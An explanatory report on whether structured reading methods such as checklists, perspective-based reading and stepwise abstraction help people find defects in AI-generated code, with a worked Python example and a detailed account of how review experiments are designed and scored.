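# Structured reading methods and human review of AI-generated code and outputs

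## What is being asked, and what a reader needs to know first

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the project accepts it. This reviewer looks for defects, which are faults that make the code depart from what was asked for. Most reviewers get no instructions on how to read, and even the experts described in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) chose their approach as they went. Papers call this "ad hoc review", and a plainer name is "unguided review". The alternative is a reading method, a set procedure for finding defects in a document or program, such as a list of questions to answer or a role to adopt while reading.

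Software engineers have disagreed about the value of such procedures for decades. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems write much of the new code at some large companies and people approve it. The question is whether reviewers who follow a reading method catch more defects in code and other material written by AI than reviewers without one. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by randomly assigning reviewers of AI-written code to a named method or to unguided review. The available evidence is indirect: experiments on formal inspection, on the review of code changes, on people checking AI output other than code, and on reviewers guided by an AI system, together with observation of reviewers at work. All of it differs from a direct test in some way, most often in who wrote the material or in what the comparison group received.

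### From the inspection meeting to the pull request

The best-known structured form of review came from IBM. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure for a team of about four. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, ran the inspection, and the program's designer, coder and tester each took part from the perspective of their own job. Before the meeting, every participant studied the material alone, along with a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections and checklists of clues for spotting them. In the meeting, one person, usually the coder, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the others raised questions. The moderator recorded and classified each error and kept the team from looking for solutions. Afterwards, the programmer fixed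 the errors and the moderator checked the fixes. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspected it again. Fagan advised limiting sessions to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

The checklists were there because Fagan thought that telling people to find errors did not ensure they would find any. He wrote that experience had shown that people "have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively".

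Fagan reported that inspections of a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing found another 8, and neither acceptance testing nor six months of use revealed any more, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. This is encouraging, but nobody read the same program without the procedure, so we do not know how much the procedure contributed. Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are looser group readings led by the author of the material. Later testing found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in the inspected sample than in the walk-through sample. However, the two practices differed in the moderator's training, the roles, the checklists and the follow-up all at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reading method, which is only one part of an inspection.

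Inspection was also expensive. Fagan's rates for the code of operating systems were 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. For a team of four, that comes to nearly 60 person-hours per thousand lines before anyone fixes anything. (Ordinary business programs went four to six times faster.)

Most organisations now use a much lighter process called modern code review. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) surveys 139 papers on it. A developer packages the changed code with a description and submits it through a web tool. On the site GitHub, this package is called a pull request because it asks the project to pull the change into its main code. Reviewers receive a notification and read the change individually, when it suits them. They comment on particular lines, discuss the comments with the developer, and then accept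 the change, reject it or send it back for more work. There is no meeting or moderator, and the rules vary considerably between projects. In the central step, which Davila and Nunes call "code checking", the reviewer assesses the change and compares it with the previous version. Reviewers are largely left to decide how to do this, and a reading method would give them a procedure.

The lighter process fixed several inefficiencies of inspection. According to *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), it also removed the structure and checks that had kept the results reliable, and theories from the inspection era do not transfer to it seamlessly. The older experiments are therefore somewhat weaker evidence about pull requests, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

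### What AI writes, and who reads it

AI-generated code ranges from a few lines that a programmer accepts in an editor to a whole pull request from a coding agent, a system that can inspect a project, change files and submit the result. Reviewers rarely know how each line was written, so *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines AI-authored pull requests as those that people perceive as substantially AI-produced. Experiments can use a stricter definition because the experimenter knows where the code came from.

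Who counts as "someone other than the author" is also less clear than it used to be. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result is in one sense checking another's work and in another sense their own. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that for 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests on GitHub, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-authored requests was 21.5%. When considering reading methods, it seems best to count that developer as a reviewer, since they too must find faults in code they did not write.

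Besides code, this report covers worked solutions to problems, explanations, specifications and factual text written by models. A defect in these might be an invalid step in a calculation, a requirement missing from a specification or a false statement in a summary. These texts matter because people increasingly have to judge them, and because many of them cannot be run like a program, so reviewers depend more on careful reading.

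In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, an article on the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Both companies build AI, so their shares of AI-generated code are probably well above average.

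Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms and compared earlier adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but the firms' finished software output did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review, which took longer and involved more comments, with a larger share of changes sent back for revision.

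It is harder to establish whether people read the code carefully enough. In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and team leads by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, but only 14% reported clear and consistently applied rules for doing so, according to Inc. Russia. In a survey by the code-review company Sonar, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet fewer than half said they review it before committing it (saving it to the project's history), according to ITPro. The two surveys may well be compatible, since a colleague can check code that the first developer did not. Review without clear, consistently applied rules appears to be the norm, so it is the right baseline for evaluating a reading method.

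### The exact question

Suppose two groups of similar reviewers receive the same material, containing the same known defects. One group follows a procedure and the other works as it pleases. The main question is whether the first group finds a larger share of the defects, which is the measure of effectiveness. Efficiency (defects found per hour) and the number of false alarms (reported defects that are not defects) matter almost as much. A method that takes twice as long might find more defects simply because people looked for longer, and a method that makes reviewers suspicious of everything might find more but also cause many wasted corrections.

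A subtler problem with the comparison is that handing someone a security checklist also tells them that security matters. If they then find more security faults, the cause might be the checklist's procedure or just knowing to look for such faults. To separate these effects, a study needs a focus-only control, a comparison group that is told what kind of defect to look for but gets no procedure.

Three nearby questions are easy to confuse with this one. Whether AI can review code is the subject of a large literature of its own. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), for example, measures how well AI review agents detect bugs, in order to decide where human oversight should go. An answer to that would tell a company which changes to send to a person, but it would leave open how the person should read them. (An AI system that guides a human reader is another matter, and does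 bear on the question.)

Whether tests would have found the defect is also a separate question. Scientists who program with AI most often check code by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% described running it to see whether it worked, 19.4% described reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. Running a program reveals a crash at once, but it can easily miss a wrong result on an input that nobody tried. Experimenters can set testing aside, as Braz and colleagues did by asking their participants to assume that the code compiled and passed all tests, so that only faults that reading could reveal remained.

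The third question is whether a better display helps. *First Come First Served* (2022) and *Does Order Matter?* (2026) both concern the order in which a review tool shows the changed files. Reordering the files changes what reviewers see first but gives them no instructions for reviewing it. The distinction between a display and a reading method is not perfectly sharp, since software can present a checklist one item at a time, but such a tool counts as a reading method because it prescribes the steps.

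### Why a procedure might help, and why it might not

One reason to expect structured reading to help is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) distinguishes two forms. People make errors of commission when they accept something wrong that the machine proposed, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem the machine failed to address, such as a missing test. Spinellis argues that language models make this bias worse because they produce the most probable continuation of a text, so even their faulty code tends to look right.

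Practitioners describe the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog articles and forum threads. One of its propositions is that reviewers read AI-written code less deeply because it looks polished, and therefore find less. Another is that reviewers read more deeply but more slowly when rules set what to review, who reviews it and which checklist to use. Both propositions reflect what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues offer them as hypotheses to test.

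A reading procedure looks most promising for finding omissions. When someone reads code from top to bottom, nothing on the page draws attention to a case the code never handles, but a question on a checklist can. This is consistent with Fagan's data, in which most of the logic errors in the Aetna program were things missing. His sample checklist for design inspections has 14 questions about what might be missing and only a handful about what might be wrong or superfluous.

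A reading procedure could also help reviewers notice when they have not understood the code. Spinellis points out that a programmer working on unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it or the work fails, whereas a reviewer can approve a change while wrongly believing they understand it. Some reading methods require the reviewer to produce something, such as a test case or a written description of what the code does. A reviewer who cannot do this at least learns that they are not ready to approve the change. This argument is based on how the methods work, and we don't yet know whether the effect is large.

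Some experimental support comes from other programming tasks. In *Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019), developers who were given a step-by-step strategy made significantly more progress at debugging than developers who chose their own approach. On a design task, the guided group wrote more tests but did not satisfy significantly more of the requirements. Participants also tended not to use the strategies unprompted, even when they had used them before, which suggests that experience alone does not make people work systematically. Debugging differs from review, however, because it starts from a known failure, whereas a reviewer does not know whether there is anything to find.

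One might instead expect a procedure to use up attention that reviewers need for the code. They must already build a mental model of the change and reason about faults that span several files, and *Does Order Matter?* cites research suggesting that such demands often exceed working memory. Keeping track of a list or a role adds to the load. A long checklist may also be of little use because people are less likely to read all of it, a concern that led Braz and colleagues to try a shortened one alongside the standard version.

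Structured reading may also narrow a reviewer's attention. A reviewer with a checklist of ten questions might answer all ten correctly and miss a defect that none of them covers. This would be a serious problem for AI-written code if its faults differ from those the checklist was designed to catch. *First Come First Served* recounts an earlier result that is mild evidence against this worry. Reviewers who saw a comment pointing out one bug did not go on to look for similar bugs at the expense of other types. But a single comment steers a reviewer much less than a procedure that occupies the whole review.

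The two expectations can both be right. Reviewers using a structured method might find more of the defects it covers, find fewer of the others, and take longer overall. The net effect would then depend on which defects the material contains. Experiments are more informative when they record the time and count defects inside and outside the method's scope separately, because a single total would not show these differences.

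## The reading methods, step by step

Reading methods differ most in what the reader has to produce, and a one-line function is enough to show why that matters.

### One function with one defect

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a Python function that returns the last page of a list. The specification says to split the list into pages of `size` items, where the final page may be shorter than the others, and to return the items on that final page. The system writes:

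```python
def last_page(items, size):
    return items[-(len(items) % size):]
```

`%` gives the remainder after a division, and `items[-2:]` gives the last two items of a list. With 10 items and a page size of 4, the remainder is 2 and the function correctly returns the last 2 items. With 8 items, the remainder is 0. Minus zero is zero, so Python starts from the beginning of the list and the function returns all 8 items instead of the last 4.

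The code is short and looks idiomatic, and with a page size of 4 it gives the right answer for about three in four list lengths. An unguided reviewer might still spot the mistake, particularly one who has made it before. A reading method could give some assurance that a reviewer who follows it will come across the 8-item case without needing luck or unusual experience.

### Checklist-based reading

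The reader starts with the code, a list of questions, and a specification if there is one. They go through the code, answer each question and report any defects they find. With the list, they don't have to remember all the places where programs tend to go wrong, which is the main reason to expect them to find more defects than an unguided reader.

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, used a typical checklist for C programs, with 27 questions that fit on one page. One column, "Where to look", listed trouble spots such as data referencing, control flow and the interface between functions. The other, "How to detect", gave the questions to ask about each.

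There is some accumulated advice on writing good items, which Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, collected for a checklist of their own:

- Each item should require a specific answer.
- Each item should concern an issue that is relevant to the code under review.
- Items on the same topic should stand together.
- Each item should state its scope, for example "for each method". Otherwise readers have to memorise large stretches of code and jump around in them.

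Their checklist had 18 items, which they adapted from lists used at Microsoft and revised after two rounds of comments from Java developers. They grouped the items by scope into general, class and method items. (In Java, a class bundles data with the functions that work on it, called methods.) The reviewer marked each item that applied as either fine or having a defect, and left the rest blank. The review tool showed a warning if someone tried to finish with items unmarked, but let them finish.

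The C checklist includes the question "Are the indices of arrays within the specific boundaries?", which seems well suited to `last_page`. But with 8 items, the function starts from index 0, which is within the list, so a reader can truthfully answer yes and miss the defect. The question may well prompt a careful reader to try extreme values, but it doesn't require them to. A better item might be "For each method, what does it return when a computed count is zero?", because it states a scope and can't be answered with just a yes. However, whoever wrote it would already need to have this kind of defect in mind.

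Laitenberger and colleagues see this as a general weakness of checklists, because the questions usually come from past defects. They add that checklists rarely explain how to answer a question and do not require readers to record their analysis, so nobody else can repeat it. Every reader also has to check everything, which can overwhelm them with detail.

### The guided checklist

A guided checklist contains the same questions, but software controls when the reviewer sees them. In the version that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues built, the review runs as follows:

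1. The tool shows the general items, which concern the change as a whole.
2. It then goes through the classes in the change. For each one it highlights the code, names the class in the question and shows only the items that are relevant to it.
3. It does the same for the methods.
4. At every stage, the reviewer must mark the current items as checked before the tool moves on.

The reviewer writes no more than with an ordinary checklist. The expected benefit is that they apply every question to every piece of code it concerns, whereas someone with a paper list might think of one or two functions and tick the box. For `last_page`, the tool would highlight the function and show the boundary question next to it. The reviewer could no longer forget the question, but they could still answer it correctly and miss the defect.

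People can struggle to keep track of the steps on their own. In early trials for *Explicit Programming Strategies*, developers received a strategy as plain text and had to switch between it and their code. Some lost their place, and others forgot to follow the strategy and went back to their usual habits. The final tool therefore kept track of the current step and left the judgments to the developer. Developers who used it described their work as more organised but more constrained.

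The loop can also become long. Suppose 4 of the 18 items are general, 5 are for classes and 9 are for methods, and a change contains 3 classes and 12 methods. If every item were relevant each time, the reviewer would have to give 4 + (5 × 3) + (9 × 12) = 127 answers, compared with 18 on the ordinary checklist. Hiding irrelevant items reduces the number, but the procedure still looks better suited to small changes than to large ones.

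### Perspective-based reading

In perspective-based reading, the reader takes the role of someone who will depend on the document and produces what that person would. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues) describes the procedure for requirements documents, which set out what a program should do before anyone writes it. A reader in the tester's role writes test cases, one in the designer's role drafts a high-level design, and one in the user's role writes a user's manual. Each reader uses what they are producing to answer questions about the document.

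The tester, for example, takes each requirement in turn and makes up tests that would show whether a program satisfies it. While doing so, they consider five questions:

1. Is there enough information to identify what to test and by what criteria?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test give the correct value in the correct units?
4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that change the test?
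5. Does the requirement make sense, given what the reader knows about the application?

These questions would be hard to answer well in the abstract, but the reader answers them while doing a task that depends on the answers, so the method should be good at revealing omissions. If the document leaves something out, the tester cannot complete a test, the designer cannot connect two components, and the manual writer does not know what to tell the user to do next.

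Laitenberger and colleagues adapted the method to C code for developers at Bosch Telecom, with one reader as a tester and another as a "code analyst". Both readers start from the code and its specification. They list the functions and draw a call graph, which is a diagram of which function uses which, and then begin with the functions that use no others. For each function, the tester devises test cases that cover every branch and loop, and writes some of them down. They then run the cases in their head and compare the results with the specification and the comments in the code. Any difference is a possible defect. (The code analyst uses stepwise abstraction, described below.)

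A tester's notes on `last_page` might look like this:

| Items in list | Page size | Expected result | What the code returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | last 2 | last 2 |
| 3 | 4 | all 3 | all 3 |
| 4 | 4 | all 4 | all 4 |
| 8 | 4 | last 4 | all 8 |
| 0 | 4 | empty list | empty list |
| 8 | 0 | specification does not say | error |

The fourth row exposes the defect because the reader has to decide what the function should return, then work out what it does return, and record the two answers side by side. The last row reveals a gap in the specification.

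The tester is less certain to write the fourth row in the first place. The function has no branches or loops, so the 10-item case alone satisfies the instruction to cover them. The 8-item case comes from a different testing rule, which Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, describes as dividing the possible inputs into classes and testing at the boundaries between them. The specification suggests two such classes, lists whose final page is full and lists whose final page is not. Even a tester who follows this rule could choose 4 items as the example of a full page, and the code handles that case correctly because the whole list is the last page. The tester's role therefore makes the reader confront the defect only if they are in the habit of choosing tests well. Basili and colleagues leave that choice to readers and tell them to use their own standard test approach.

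Perspective-based reading was designed for teams, and a simple model by Laitenberger and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose that a reader with a checklist has the same probability P of finding any given defect. A reader with a role has a higher probability, H, of finding the defects which that role targets, and a lower probability, L, of finding the rest. If two readers work independently, and their two roles between them target all the defects, the expected share that at least one of them finds is:

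- for two checklist readers, 1 − (1 − P)²
- for two readers with different roles, 1 − (1 − H)(1 − L)

With P = 0.5, the checklist pair finds 75% of the defects. With H = 0.8 and L = 0.12, the pair with roles finds about 82%. But if each role targets half of the defects, one of those readers working alone would find only 46%, compared with 50% for a single checklist reader. If the roles are too narrow, even the pair can find fewer defects than the checklist pair. With H = 0.6 and L = 0.1, for example, the pair with roles finds 64%.

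In the model, with H = 0.8 and L = 0.46, two readers with different roles both find the same defect more often than two checklist readers would (37% of defects against 25%), yet together they find more, about 89%. The advantage of roles therefore depends on how much each reader gains on the defects their role targets compared with what they lose on the others. The common explanation, that roles help by stopping readers from finding the same defects, is wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because the real probabilities are unknown and readers probably aren't fully independent. Still, they suggest that a single reviewer of a pull request should not expect the benefit that a team gets from dividing up the roles.

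A team that wants a new role has to write its own instructions. Laitenberger and colleagues recommend finding out what information a person in that role needs from the document, then writing steps that make the reader extract and record it. Questions come last, and should be included only if the reader can answer them using what they learned from the steps. A maintainer, who will have to change the code later, was their main candidate for a third role.

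### Stepwise abstraction

In stepwise abstraction, the reader works out what the program does from the code and only then compares the result with what it was supposed to do. The inputs are again the code and its specification. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, summarise the method as identifying the basic building blocks of the program, determining the function of each, and combining these into a function for the whole. The instructions for the code analyst at Bosch Telecom spell this out:

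1. Draw the call graph and start with the functions that use no others.
2. Highlight each group of assignments (statements that give a value to a variable) and work out what it accomplishes.
3. Combine the groups, taking conditions and loops into account, and work out what the larger piece accomplishes.
4. Repeat this until you can say what the whole function does, and write that down.
5. Compare your description with the comments and the specification, and investigate every difference.

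For `last_page`, the reader might write:

- `len(items) % size` is the number of items left over after filling as many whole pages as possible. Call it r. It lies between 0 and `size` − 1.
- `items[-r:]` is the last r items if r is at least 1, and the whole list if r is 0.
- The function therefore returns the leftover items, or the whole list if there are none.

The specification requires the final page, so the description does not match it when r is 0. The reader finds this case without having to think of a list with 8 items, because an accurate description of the remainder includes zero. A reader who forgets how Python treats minus zero might write "returns the last r items" and wrongly conclude that a list of 8 produces an empty page, but they would still see that the function fails when the items divide evenly into pages.

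The method fails if the reader writes "returns the last page", because that only repeats what the function's name suggests and takes no analysis. Laitenberger and colleagues anticipate a similar problem when they advise readers to make their descriptions as formal as possible and to avoid relying on assumptions. Good names and fluent comments make it more tempting to skip the analysis, which may be a particular problem with code from language models. Basili and Selby used programs without comments, which they regarded as the worst case for readers, since comments describing what each segment does would probably have helped, and readers could have ignored any they did not trust.

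Stepwise abstraction is probably the most demanding of these methods. Basili describes it as a personal skill that improves with practice. It also requires a specification precise enough to compare with the reader's description of the code, but a pull request may include only a sentence or two about the purpose of the change. Without a precise specification, the reader can describe accurately what the code does but has to judge for themselves whether that behavior was intended.

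### Usage-based reading

Usage-based reading is meant to find the defects that would matter most to users, whereas the procedures so far treat all defects as equally worth finding. Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin's *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading* gives an example from a taxi management system. Its most serious class of faults includes one that prevents the operator from logging in, and its least serious includes a mix-up between two signals in a diagram. An unguided reader could easily spend as long on the diagram as on the login.

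The reader needs the design or code under review, the requirements, and a set of use cases, which describe what people do with the system. Someone has to rank the use cases beforehand by importance to users, for instance by comparing them in pairs. The reader first skims all the documents, then traces the most important use case through the design or code, checking it against the requirements and reporting any faults. They repeat this with the next use case until they have covered them all or run out of time. In a stricter variant, each use case has its own time budget, usually larger for the more important ones.

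The reader writes down only the faults. In perspective-based reading, someone in the user's role might write use cases and find problems while writing them. Here the use cases already exist, and the reader follows them through the material. This gives the reader less work, but someone else has to prepare and rank the use cases.

If the most important use case were "a customer opens the last page of their orders", the reader would reach `last_page` early and know what the customer should see. But the use case probably wouldn't include the number of orders, and a reader who assumed 10 would find nothing wrong. If it included 8 orders and 4 to a page, the reader would find the defect by tracing it, just as they would with a test case.

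### Reading the tests first

Many code changes include automated tests, and some reviewers read these first. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) defines this practice as examining the changed test code before the changed production code (the code that the finished program runs). The reviewer learns from the tests what the change is supposed to do, then reads the production code with that in mind, and doesn't need to write anything down.

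Reading tests first can help because tests can stand in for a missing specification. *Test Driven Code Review* (Zembrod, 2010), a post on Google's testing blog, recommends this order because tests show what the new code is for and how other code will call it. An unguided reader who starts with the production code may base their idea of what is correct on the code they are checking. However, Zembrod found that some tests did not reveal the code's purpose. Spadini and colleagues report that most developers prefer to start with production code because they consider it more critical, and that poor test code and a lack of suitable tools also discourage reading tests first.

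Suppose the only test for `last_page` uses 10 items and a page size of 4. Reading the test first shows the reviewer what a last page is, but it also directs their attention to a case that works. If the same AI system wrote both the function and the test, it may have overlooked full pages in both. A reviewer who considers which lists the tests leave out has a good chance of finding the defect, but the procedure doesn't include that step. It would be easy to add, for example by having reviewers write down a missing test case before they open the production code.

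### Less to hold in mind, or more to do

There are two main explanations of why such procedures might work, and they lead to somewhat different advice. One comes from cognitive load theory. Working memory holds information for a short time while a person uses it, and its capacity is limited. Cognitive load is the amount of working memory that a task takes up, and performance drops considerably when the load exceeds the capacity. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues apply the theory to code review and distinguish three kinds of load:

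- **Intrinsic load** comes from the complexity of the task itself, and depends on how many interacting elements a person must handle at once. In `last_page` these are the length, the remainder, the minus sign and the way Python selects part of a list.
- **Extraneous load** comes from handling information that is unnecessary or badly presented. Searching other files to find out what `size` means would add to it.
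- **Germane load** comes from effort that helps to solve the task, such as working out what happens when the remainder is 0.

Intrinsic load is the hardest to change because reviewers usually cannot choose how complex the code is. A good procedure should therefore mostly reduce extraneous load, leaving more capacity for productive effort. An ordinary checklist does this by signalling, or giving cues about what to look at. The guided checklist also divides the task into segments, hides questions that do not apply, and highlights the relevant code to reduce time spent searching. On this theory it should work better than an ordinary checklist, but load measurements by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues gave only mixed support for it.

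The rival explanation is that a procedure helps by making the reader do more. Laitenberger and colleagues argue that readers who have to produce a call graph, a description or a set of test cases must work actively with the code, while other readers can passively scan it. They expected perspective-based reading to take each reader at least as much effort as a checklist. In *Software Inspections We Can Trust*, Parnas's first principle for an inspection procedure is likewise that all reviewers must actively use the code. The written work also shows colleagues which cases the reader considered.

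The explanations are partly compatible, since active work is much the same as germane load. A procedure could reduce wasted effort and increase useful effort. These two changes could cancel out in a questionnaire that gives a single score for total load, which makes the theory hard to test that way.

The two explanations differ more clearly in what they imply software should do for the reviewer. A tool that wrote the test cases or described each function would seem to be an improvement if the benefit comes from a lighter load, but it might remove what makes the procedure effective if the benefit comes from active work. Active work seems the better explanation for a defect like the one in `last_page`. One line of code hardly strains anyone's memory, and people would miss the defect because nothing made them work through the case. Load is more plausible for defects that only become visible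 when someone compares distant parts of a program. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reviewers with a larger working memory are better at finding defects of that kind.

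## How an experiment on reading methods is designed and scored

If reviewers with a reading method find more defects than reviewers without one, the method may be the reason. But the reviewers who used it might also have been more skilled, had more practice by then, spent longer on the task, or known what kind of defect to expect. Most of the design choices in these experiments are meant to rule out one of these alternatives.

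### Material and reviewers

To calculate the share of defects a reviewer found, experimenters need to know how many there were. They usually seed the material, which means inserting defects on purpose. Basili and colleagues, who tested perspective-based reading on software developers at NASA, put 29 defects into a 17-page specification for a cash machine and 27 into a 16-page one for a parking garage. Natural defects, which the original author made by accident, are more realistic, but the count leaves out any that nobody has discovered. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues used both kinds in changes to the text editor jEdit.

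Seeding defects can favour the method under test, because the same people often choose the defects and write the instructions. The checklist by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had at least one item related to every defect in the material, though no item gave a defect away. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can use a good checklist, but it doesn't show how they would do with one that misses some of the defects, as a real checklist will. Natural defects are also preferable for studying AI-written code, because a fault that a researcher plants in a model's code is still a human fault.

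The defects also need to be hard enough that some reviewers miss them and easy enough that others find them. Braz and colleagues ran 13 pilot sessions, partly to check how often people found the planted defects. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, as happened in the study by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, scores can't differ much between methods.

Most participants are students, mainly because professionals are expensive. In the mid-1990s, Basili and colleagues estimated that a NASA developer cost $500 a day or more, and they could expect only 12 to 18 developers for each two-day run. Students may be good enough for comparing two methods that are new to everyone. They are less suitable for comparing a method with unguided review, because they lack the years of habit that professionals draw on when reviewing without a method. Experiments on students therefore probably overstate how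 much a method would help experienced reviewers.

### Separate groups or a crossover

The simplest design assigns each reviewer at random to one method. But people differ a great deal in how well they review, and in a small experiment chance can easily put the better ones in the same group. The alternative is to have everyone use both methods on different material, and to compare each person's two scores. If different people use the methods in different orders, this is a crossover. It is the most common design in the field, according to Vegas, Apa and Juristo, in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, who found it in 68 of 124 experiments with human participants published between 2012 and 2014. A crossover with two methods and two programs might look like this:

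| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unguided, program X | checklist, program Y |
| 2 | checklist, program X | unguided, program Y |
| 3 | unguided, program Y | checklist, program X |
| 4 | checklist, program Y | unguided, program X |

Each method appears equally often in each session and with each program, so practice, tiredness and an unusually hard program should affect both methods alike.

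A crossover design can need far fewer participants than a design with separate groups. The reduction depends on the correlation r between the same person's two scores. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues point out in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* that few researchers report this correlation. In the simplest case, a crossover needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as separate groups do. That is half as many if r is 0, because each person supplies two scores, and a quarter as many if r is 0.5.

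The main drawback is carryover, in which the effect of one method persists while the person is using the next. Group 2 will probably remember some of the checklist when told to review however they like. That would raise their unguided score, and the experiment would understate the benefit of the checklist. Medical researchers can wait for a drug to leave the patient's body before giving the next one, but Vegas and colleagues note that software engineering has no equivalent, because people can't unlearn a technique at will. With only two orders, carryover also looks the same in the data as several other effects. Adding groups that use the same method twice helps to tell these effects apart, and using a separate group for each method avoids carryover altogether.

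Experimenters have mostly ignored carryover. None of the 38 crossover papers that Vegas and colleagues assessed had dealt with it in the design. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) reviewed 67 later experiments, with a median of 21 participants, in a follow-up with the same main title, *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*. Only about 3% of those experiments included carryover in the analysis. All 67 came from papers that cited the earlier guidelines, so the field as a whole is probably worse.

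Basili and colleagues had everyone use their usual method on the first day and perspective-based reading on the second, so that the new method could not influence how they used the usual one. With this order, anything participants learned about the exercise on the first day counts in favour of perspective-based reading. A group that used its usual method on both days would have shown the effect of this practice, but there were too few participants to form one, and the volunteers in it would have learned nothing.

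The order within each day may have mattered too. On the first day people read a NASA document and then a general one, and on the second day they did the reverse. If tired people find less, this order helps the new method on general documents and hurts it on NASA documents. A 2015 reanalysis of the data from Basili and colleagues, on the blog The Shape of Code, found that people detected a higher share of defects in whichever document they read first that day. In a model that included reading order and the kind of document, perspective-based reading made no noticeable difference to detection.

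### Training, and whether people follow the method

Participants need some training to use a method, and the comparison group should get the same amount of practice with the same kind of material. Otherwise the experiment partly measures practice. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues gave everyone a short tutorial, including the unguided group. An experiment with brief training is a fair test of what happens when a company hands its reviewers a checklist, but a poor test of stepwise abstraction, which takes practice to learn.

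Some people still ignore the method. In the NASA experiment, the more experienced developers were more likely to do so, and one reported, "I reverted to what I normally do." This is easiest to detect when the method requires people to produce something, such as test cases. A ticked box is much weaker evidence that they followed it. Braz and colleagues warned people who left checklist items unanswered and later asked whether they had skipped any. A few still said that they had read the list only after the review or had not considered it at all.

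The safer analysis keeps everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, including reviewers who ignored their assigned method. I would not trust a result that excluded them, because this would probably remove the less careful reviewers from the guided group only, since the unguided group has no method to ignore. People who quit cause a similar problem. Of the 522 who opened the online experiment by Braz and colleagues, 357 did not finish. If a long checklist drives away impatient reviewers, the ones who remain will look better whether or not the checklist helps.

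### What the focus-only control is for

Suppose that 20% of unguided reviewers find a certain security fault, and 50% of reviewers with a security checklist find it. The checklist seems to raise detection by 30 percentage points. Now add a focus-only group, who are told to look for security faults but get no checklist, and suppose that 45% of them find it. Then 25 of the 30 points came from knowing what to look for, and following the checklist added 5. If 60% of the focus-only group had found the fault, following the checklist would have lowered detection by 10 points. The results for the first two groups would be the same in both cases, so a study without the focus-only group cannot show how much of the gain came from following the checklist.

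Braz and colleagues included a focus-only group, which received a definition of a vulnerability and an instruction to look for security issues. Ideally, this group also gets the same tutorial and time as the others.

It matters whether the effect comes from the instruction to think about security or from the checklist, even to a company that only cares about the total, because the instruction takes one sentence while the checklist takes time in every review.

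The control is harder to define for a broad checklist. Reviewers can learn what to look for from the topic of a question, such as array boundaries, so a group that hears all 18 topics on a list has more or less received the list. The experiment can then test only whether it helps to answer every question, in order, for every piece of code. A control is easier to define for stepwise abstraction, because its steps don't mention any particular type of defect.

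### Scoring one reviewer

Precision, the share of reported defects that are real, is a useful measure alongside effectiveness (the share of known defects found) and efficiency (defects found per hour).

Suppose two reviewers read the same program, which has 10 known defects.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Defects found | 4 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1 | 4 |
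| Effectiveness | 40% | 50% |
| Efficiency | 8 per hour | 5 per hour |
| Precision | 4/5 = 80% | 5/9 = 56% |

B is more effective and A is better on everything else. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed defect would do. If the program's author needs 10 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, A's review takes 40 minutes in total and B's takes 100, so finding the one additional defect took an extra hour of people's time. An hour is little time to spend on finding a fault that would expose passwords, but a lot for a misaligned button.

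Efficiency, the number of defects found per hour, can be misleading when reviews differ in length. Reviewers tend to find the easy defects first, so a group that reviews for longer may have a lower efficiency even if it found defects just as fast at the start. A common time limit removes this problem but penalises slow methods. It seems better to let reviewers finish and to record when they make each comment, so that the experimenter can compare the groups at any point.

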